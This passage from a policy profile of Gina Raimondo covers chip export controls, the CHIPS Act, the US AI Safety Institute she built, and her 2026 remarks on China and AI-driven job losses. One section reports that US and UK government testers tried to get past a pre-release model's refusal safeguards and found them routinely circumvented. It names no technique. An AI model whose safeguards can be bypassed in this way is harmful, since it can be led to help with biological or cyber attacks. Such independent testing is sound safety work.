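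The other reading is that she had always seen controls as a way to gain time for investment. Estevez, who ran BIS for her, recalls that she believed the controls would work only for a limited time. At Georgetown she had presented restrictions and subsidies as parts of one policy. In April 2024 she told an interviewer that Huawei's newest chip was "years behind" American ones because "We've out-innovated China", according to Fortune (2024). She did not mention the controls in that explanation.

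Her words in the Journal support a reading between these two. She ranked the policies but did not call for an end to the controls. The article also says she believed that the controls had not held back China's progress and that they remained important, but both statements are the reporters' paraphrases. Her department's actions also suggest that she did not think controls were useless. Three weeks before the interview, it issued what she called the strongest controls yet, and three weeks afterwards it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the widest of all.

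Still, "fool's errand" is hard to reconcile with a promise never to let China catch up. She had come to expect less of the controls, or at least to say so openly. She also had a reason to stress the subsidies that month, because Donald Trump, who was about to take office, had called the CHIPS Act "so bad" and wanted to use tariffs instead.

### Did the controls slow China?

The controls' effect should be clearest in computing power, where China is far behind. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that the site has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best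 ones are less energy-efficient. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That is less than a quarter of the number of American chips BIS later approved for sale to China in six months.

Chinese AI models are much closer to American ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. *U.S. Economic Security*, a Council on Foreign Relations task force report by Muzinich, Raimondo and colleagues (2025), found that Chinese models narrowed the gap with American models by an average of 80 percent on four benchmarks in 2024.

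None of these figures isolates the effect of the controls. The Horinger comparison covers only two sites, and the gap between them widens whenever SpaceX adds chips, even if nothing changes in China. Huawei's output depends on the skill of its manufacturer, SMIC, and on Dutch and Japanese restrictions as well as American ones. The controls also gave Beijing a stronger reason to support Huawei, so they may have reduced its output at first but raised it in the long run.

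The three-month lag is an even worse test, because Chinese developers never lost access to American chips. For most of the period they could buy Nvidia's redesigned chips and rent better ones abroad. They also benefited from more efficient training methods, which chip controls do not restrict. Raschka's figure leaves out the stronger models that American labs have not released. Above all, nobody can observe how far China would have got without the controls.

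"Speed bumps" fits this evidence better than "fool's errand". The controls did not stop China from building models close to the best public ones, but China has a severe shortage of chips, which probably limits how many models it can train and how many customers it can serve.

### What the Act has produced

In February 2024 Raimondo said that the United States made none of the leading-edge chips that AI needed. By November 2025 she could point out that TSMC had made Nvidia's Blackwell, one of the most advanced AI chips, in Arizona. Intel also began production with its newest process in Arizona that autumn. Both results came well before 2030.

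Other parts of the plan have been delayed or changed. In February 2025 Intel delayed the opening of its first Ohio factory to 2030 or 2031, at or beyond the date Raimondo had used to choose projects. In August the Trump administration turned Intel's unpaid grants into shares, which gave the government about 10 percent of the company. Intel then received $5.7 billion early, under an amended agreement that kept limits on expanding in certain countries but dropped the project milestones Raimondo had relied on to hold Intel to its promises.

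The same month, the Commerce Department moved to take back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, the non-profit that ran her national chip research centre. She had told her staff to build the centre for "the decades to come". Congress, however, raised the tax credit from 25 to 35 percent in July 2025.

It is too early to judge the 20 percent target. The United States can make these chips at a working factory in Arizona, but the country's share of world output also depends on how fast Taiwan and South Korea expand. Raimondo's broader hope, that the country could house the whole supply chain from raw silicon to packaging, looks further off. When TSMC made the first Blackwell wafers in Arizona, it still had to send them to Taiwan for advanced packaging. The task force she co-chaired found that the United States imported 60 to 80 percent of its chipmaking chemicals and relied on Taiwan for the substrates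 that finished chips sit on.

### Her position since leaving office

The task force report defines winning in AI as leading in the technology, capturing a dominant share of the world market and slowing the spread of advanced capabilities to adversaries. It therefore keeps both halves of the policy Raimondo ran as secretary, recommending investment in chemicals, circuit boards and substrates, along with tougher penalties for breaking export controls and more technical staff to enforce them. It also warns that the government cannot fully enforce the existing controls. Members endorsed the report's general thrust rather than every finding, so it is weaker evidence of Raimondo's own views than her interviews.

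Democrats have since made a similar complaint about enforcement. Senator Maria Cantwell said in November 2026 that the department "fails to enforce its own controls", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026).

Raimondo told McKinsey that export controls should be "precision strikes" on the most sophisticated chips and the equipment for making them, and should apply only where the United States is truly ahead. She gave a commercial reason for keeping them narrow. She said she used to tell Biden, "We want the world to run on American AI rails," meaning American data centres, models and chips. The sales caps in her own department's AI Diffusion Rule are hard to reconcile with that goal.

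She has also criticised how the Trump administration supports companies. She worries that companies part-owned by the government may expect it to rescue them and become less competitive. She prefers one-time subsidies and tax incentives, which leave fewer investment decisions to politicians. At the task force's launch she was milder about the Intel deal, saying that "different approaches work" but that investments should follow a strategy rather than be one-off deals.

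In October 2026, Raimondo again argued for outcompeting China on AI in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI*, but this time she also called for cooperation on its risks. The following month, President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive, and the company's shares rose sharply. *When Nvidia's Stock Price Trumps National Security, What Happens?* (Harwood, 2026) quotes her response: "We cannot put a price on America's national security." She had told chip executives much the same at the Reagan forum three years earlier.

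## The US AI Safety Institute and her remarks on AI risk

President Biden asked Raimondo to control access to the chips that train the most advanced AI models and to ensure that the models were safe, according to Time's *How U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is navigating America's AI future* (2024). She could use BIS's licensing powers to control the chips, but for safety her department had to build a new body inside NIST, which never had the power to stop a company from releasing a model.

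### The launch at Bletchley Park

In July 2023, leading American AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models rigorously and guard against unauthorised release. Raimondo helped secure these promises, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). On 30 October, Biden issued an executive order that required developers of models posing risks to national security, the economy or public health to give the government the results of safety tests they ran themselves before release (Sandle and Shepardson, *US to launch its own AI safety institute*, 2023).

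Vice President Kamala Harris and the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute two days later, while Harris and Raimondo were in Britain for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit* lists other American initiatives from that day, including draft rules for federal agencies' use of AI and a declaration on its military use.

The department said the institute would concentrate on the most advanced models and gave it three tasks:

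- develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models;
- develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content;
- provide environments in which researchers can test models for known and emerging risks.

The second task included watermarking, or building a signal into AI output so that software can recognise it later. NIST (2023) listed this among its duties under the executive order, along with benchmarks for auditing what AI systems can do. NIST had the right experience, since it had published a framework for managing AI risks that January. But the framework was voluntary for companies, and the new institute worked on the same basis.

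In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo promised a formal partnership with Britain's new safety institute and a consortium of companies, universities and non-profits. She also compared AI to nuclear weapons. "In the nuclear age, superpowers came together to cooperate," she said, adding that AI would need every country's commitment to prevent misuse.

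### Building the institute

Raimondo chose the institute's leaders in February 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had worked on the executive order, became director. Elham Tabassi, the NIST scientist who had led work on the agency's risk framework, became chief technology officer.

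The consortium started work the same month. NIST had opened it to any organisation with relevant skills, and asked members to contribute expertise, models, data, infrastructure or space for visiting researchers. Raimondo moderated a discussion with leading developers at the launch, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo's AI Roundtable*. The consortium gave a small government office access to experts it could not have afforded to hire, but some of them worked for companies whose models the office was supposed to evaluate.

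Raimondo signed the agreement with Britain in April to keep the two institutes' tests and guidelines aligned. "We aren't running away from these concerns – we're running at them," she said at the ceremony. In May she published the institute's strategy, which the U.S. Department of Commerce described in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The strategy identified basic gaps in the science, such as the lack of standard measures for frontier AI and of well-developed methods for testing it. The institute would work on these gaps, spread good practice and help other organisations do the same.

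That month a radio interviewer asked Raimondo whether the institute could prevent AI companies from doing harm. "Ultimately, Congress needs to act," she replied (transcript, Tri States Public Radio, *Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo says "Congress needs to act"*, 2024). She said her department would work on the science and set standards, but fines or criminal penalties would require a new law.

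Earlier in the interview she had gone further, saying that her department would be "testing all of the most sophisticated models before they're released". At the time the institute had no right to see an unreleased model and no announced agreement with any developer. It signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026, more than a year after she left office.

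### The first joint test

In November 2024 the American and British institutes published preliminary results from their first joint test, which examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Time reports that they measured the model's biological and cyber capabilities and its performance on software and development tasks. They also tried to get past the safeguards meant to make it refuse harmful requests.

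Both institutes found that the model's safeguards could be "routinely circumvented", and noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems. The result was useful because the testers did not work for Anthropic. But the company had released the model in October, about four weeks before the public learned of the finding. In December the institutes published a similar test of OpenAI's o1.

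### Money, access and law

The institute was very small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its successor's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. BIS received about 19 times that $10 million in 2023. Raimondo tried to compensate by borrowing people and knowledge. Besides the consortium, the institute chaired a taskforce with the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, which had their own experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. She also appealed to scientists to accept government pay because the work mattered.

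Other critics objected that a company could refuse to take part. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the San Francisco meeting that "we absolutely have to make the testing mandatory", because otherwise nobody could verify that companies were keeping their own safety promises. The Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, quoted Amodei with approval and argued that the dangers were too great for the country to trust the companies blindly. Amodei also had a commercial reason to favour a mandate, since Anthropic already let the institute test its models and a law would require its rivals to do the same.

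Raimondo answered that voluntary work would spare the industry "overly burdensome regulation" and that the companies themselves had pushed for the safety institutes. Their support got the institute access to unreleased models within a year of its launch, which a bill in Congress might not have done. But their support is weaker evidence that the arrangement was strict enough, because companies have little reason to oppose testing they can refuse.

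The department had created the institute to carry out an executive order, so a new president could revoke the order and a new commerce secretary could change the institute's purpose without a vote in Congress. Raimondo knew that enforcement needed legislation, but when she left, Congress had passed no law providing for enforcement or establishing the institute.

### The San Francisco speech

On 20 November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election, Raimondo opened the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. She had announced the network in May. Its members were the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the European Commission. They chose three subjects for joint work: the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of large general-purpose models, and risk assessment for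 advanced systems.

Her speech was the darkest she gave on AI as secretary. In the prepared text, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, she said that earlier technologies had automated particular tasks and workers had eventually found new jobs, but that AI was different because it had "the potential to replace the human mind". She added that some experts feared it could lead to human extinction, but did not say how likely she thought this was. CAIP quotes her as asking at the event, "Why would we choose to allow AI to replace us?"

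Raimondo meant the question as an argument against fatalism. She said people were developing the technology, so they could decide what it would look like. Her two principles were that developers must not release models that endanger people and that AI must serve people instead of the reverse. She also compared AI to global supply chains, which companies had arranged for efficiency and profit until they became brittle and American workers lost their jobs.

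The first principle went beyond what her department could do. "If we can't certify an AI system is safe, it shouldn't be released," the prepared text reads, but a few paragraphs later she assured companies that the institute was "not a regulator". No part of the American government certified AI models. Her rule would also have been hard to apply to the model the institutes had just tested. Its safeguards failed routinely, but so did those of other models, and such failures are much more serious in a model that can give real help with a biological weapon. A certifier would need to set limits on capability as well as on safeguards, and Raimondo proposed neither in the speech.

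Raimondo told the audience that none of this would hold companies back. "Safety breeds trust. Trust speeds adoption. Adoption leads to more innovation," she said, according to Euronews' *AI experts and officials gather to discuss safety amid Trump administration uncertainty* (2024). The argument is plausible for customers such as hospitals and banks, which may not buy a system until someone independent has checked it. It is weaker when a test delays a release or finds a fault that is expensive to fix. She gave no evidence for any of the three steps, and her later remarks make the first look incomplete. In July 2026 she said Americans were slow to adopt AI because they feared for their jobs, distrusted large technology companies and worried about electricity prices. Testing models for dangerous capabilities addresses none of these concerns.

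She was also unclear about how fast AI should be developed. She said the speech was not "about slowing innovation", but she asked developers to work at a pace that would let society adjust without displacing workers. If the technology is advancing faster than workers can retrain, the choice is between slowing down and accepting layoffs, and she did not say which she would choose.

### Safety cooperation without China

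China did not belong to the network, although its government had sent delegates to Bletchley and signed the summit's declaration on AI risk. Its developers were close to the frontier. Time noted that on the day of Raimondo's speech, the Chinese lab DeepSeek announced a model thought to be the first to rival OpenAI's o1 at step-by-step reasoning. In a recorded message to the meeting, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, said the Chinese Communist Party must not "write the rules of the road".

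Raimondo had used similar language in May, when she said she wanted "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust" to write the rules. This does not fit well with her nuclear comparison at Bletchley, because the nuclear agreements she had in mind were useful for binding rivals, and the United States had little need for a treaty to restrain its allies. When the radio interviewer pressed her on China's absence, she said the department was starting with like-minded countries and that "we've got work to do with China".

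Raimondo suggested that the US and China might agree on a common standard for some uses of AI. She told an interviewer that no one wanted AI to launch nuclear weapons or help terrorists make biological ones. Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, took a small step in that direction in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Cooperation of this kind is compatible with the chip controls. During the Cold War, the United States negotiated arms treaties with the Soviet Union while restricting exports to it. In practice, though, governments have to reveal something about what their best models can do to compare safety tests, and China has good reason to hide this from a country that is trying to hold back its AI industry.

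### The institute after Raimondo

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which ended the duty to report safety tests, but he kept the institute. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to study demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, examine foreign AI systems, and guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

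The institute's testing changed less than the removal of "safety" from its name suggests. Raimondo had told the San Francisco meeting that the institute was "laser focused" on risks to national security and public safety. Heather West of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, predicted at the time that the new administration would not do "a 180" on this work.

West was right about the tests. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported the May 2026 agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, which let the government evaluate models before release. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. The centre had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new administration's instructions. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Digital Policy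 Alert (2026).

Openness and independence have fared worse. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that month, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not released the text. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration has not explained how it will check compliance.

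The centre has also lacked steady leadership. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Lutnick had already invited two White House officials to help run the centre. The centre also has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

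Some critics fear that the White House will now alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think the centre may gain influence and money from being closer to the president. The administration could make these changes on its own authority because Congress had never set the centre's duties in law. Raimondo had told the San Francisco meeting that "this room is bigger than politics". Trump's officials did expand the testing, but control over the results has not stayed separate from politics.

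### Her 2026 remarks on China and jobs

Since leaving office, Raimondo has kept calling for an agreement with China, but has used tougher language about China itself. In One Decision's podcast episode *US-China AI Race (ft Gina Raimondo), Kyiv Shakeup, Kash to Moscow* (July 2026), she said that "China's not our friend" and that experts on bioterrorism and cybersecurity had told her the only real protection was to have the more capable technology. She also agreed with the host that AI needed something like nuclear détente. She said the United States needed regulation "ASAP" and should agree on rules with China for safety, cybersecurity and bioterrorism. She believed, from her conversations in government, that China wanted this too.

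Raimondo made the same case for both competing and cooperating in her TIME article of 1 October. Twelve days later, at a Bloomberg forum in New Delhi, she said that no country, company or industry could manage AI alone and that countries needed common standards. The Chinese news site Phoenix reported her remarks in *曾主掌对华芯片管制的美前商务部长，喊话AI全球合作* (2026) and noted the contrast with her old role running the chip controls.

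Her two aims are compatible as long as cooperation is limited to dangers that both governments fear from someone else, such as terrorists, because neither side has to give up its lead to keep a weapon recipe from a third party. The aims conflict when the danger comes from the race itself. If safety depends on being ahead, as she said on the podcast, each country has a reason to release models sooner and test them less. In San Francisco, she had warned against that kind of reckless competition.

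In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a dialogue with China in which the two governments would exchange methods for testing models before release and tell each other about serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Neither government committed to slowing AI development. The Trump administration has started on something close to the cooperation Raimondo had described, but well short of the binding rules she wanted.

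She now focuses mostly on jobs. In an interview reported in Axios' *Raimondo charts moderate AI lane, leaves door open to 2028 run* (2026), she said she expected "a lot of layoffs pretty fast" and worried most about the next two to five years. "The problem isn't AI. The problem is we don't have a plan for transition," she said. She rejected a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, as a "cop out". She also opposed following Europe on regulation because Europe "has no great AI companies". Three months later she called for American regulation as soon as possible, apparently more because of terrorism and cyberattacks than the labour market.

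In June 2026 Raimondo and Eric Holcomb, a Republican former governor of Indiana, founded RAISE US, a non-profit that works with states and employers to retrain workers. She is its chief executive. According to the Associated Press' *One of the Democratic Party's brightest stars is co-founding a group* (2026), it started with more than $500 million and programmes in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. It is also studying corporate tax changes that would encourage companies to keep people employed. Raimondo warned that unemployment could reach a level that would "destabilize our country and our democracy".

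Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation are among the group's main partners, and The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) describes two dozen companies and philanthropies as its backers. This is a conflict of interest, because AI companies benefit if the public treats job losses as a training problem, which leaves them free to keep selling products that replace workers. The money gives her a reason not to propose remedies her backers would dislike, such as limits on how fast employers may automate. It does not explain how she came to her view, because in San Francisco, eighteen months before the group existed, she had already called for better retraining and warned of mass unemployment.

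Her forecast remains unproven. At Harvard on 18 November 2026, someone asked how she and Holcomb reconciled their warnings with historically low unemployment. Holcomb replied that the figures obscure AI's effects, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026). Raimondo said that entry-level workers could suffer most and that she had "almost no confidence" that the federal government would act before a crisis. By then, RAISE US had raised $750 million. She planned to spend some of it on a year of paid service for young workers in Maryland, in fields such as health care and teaching.
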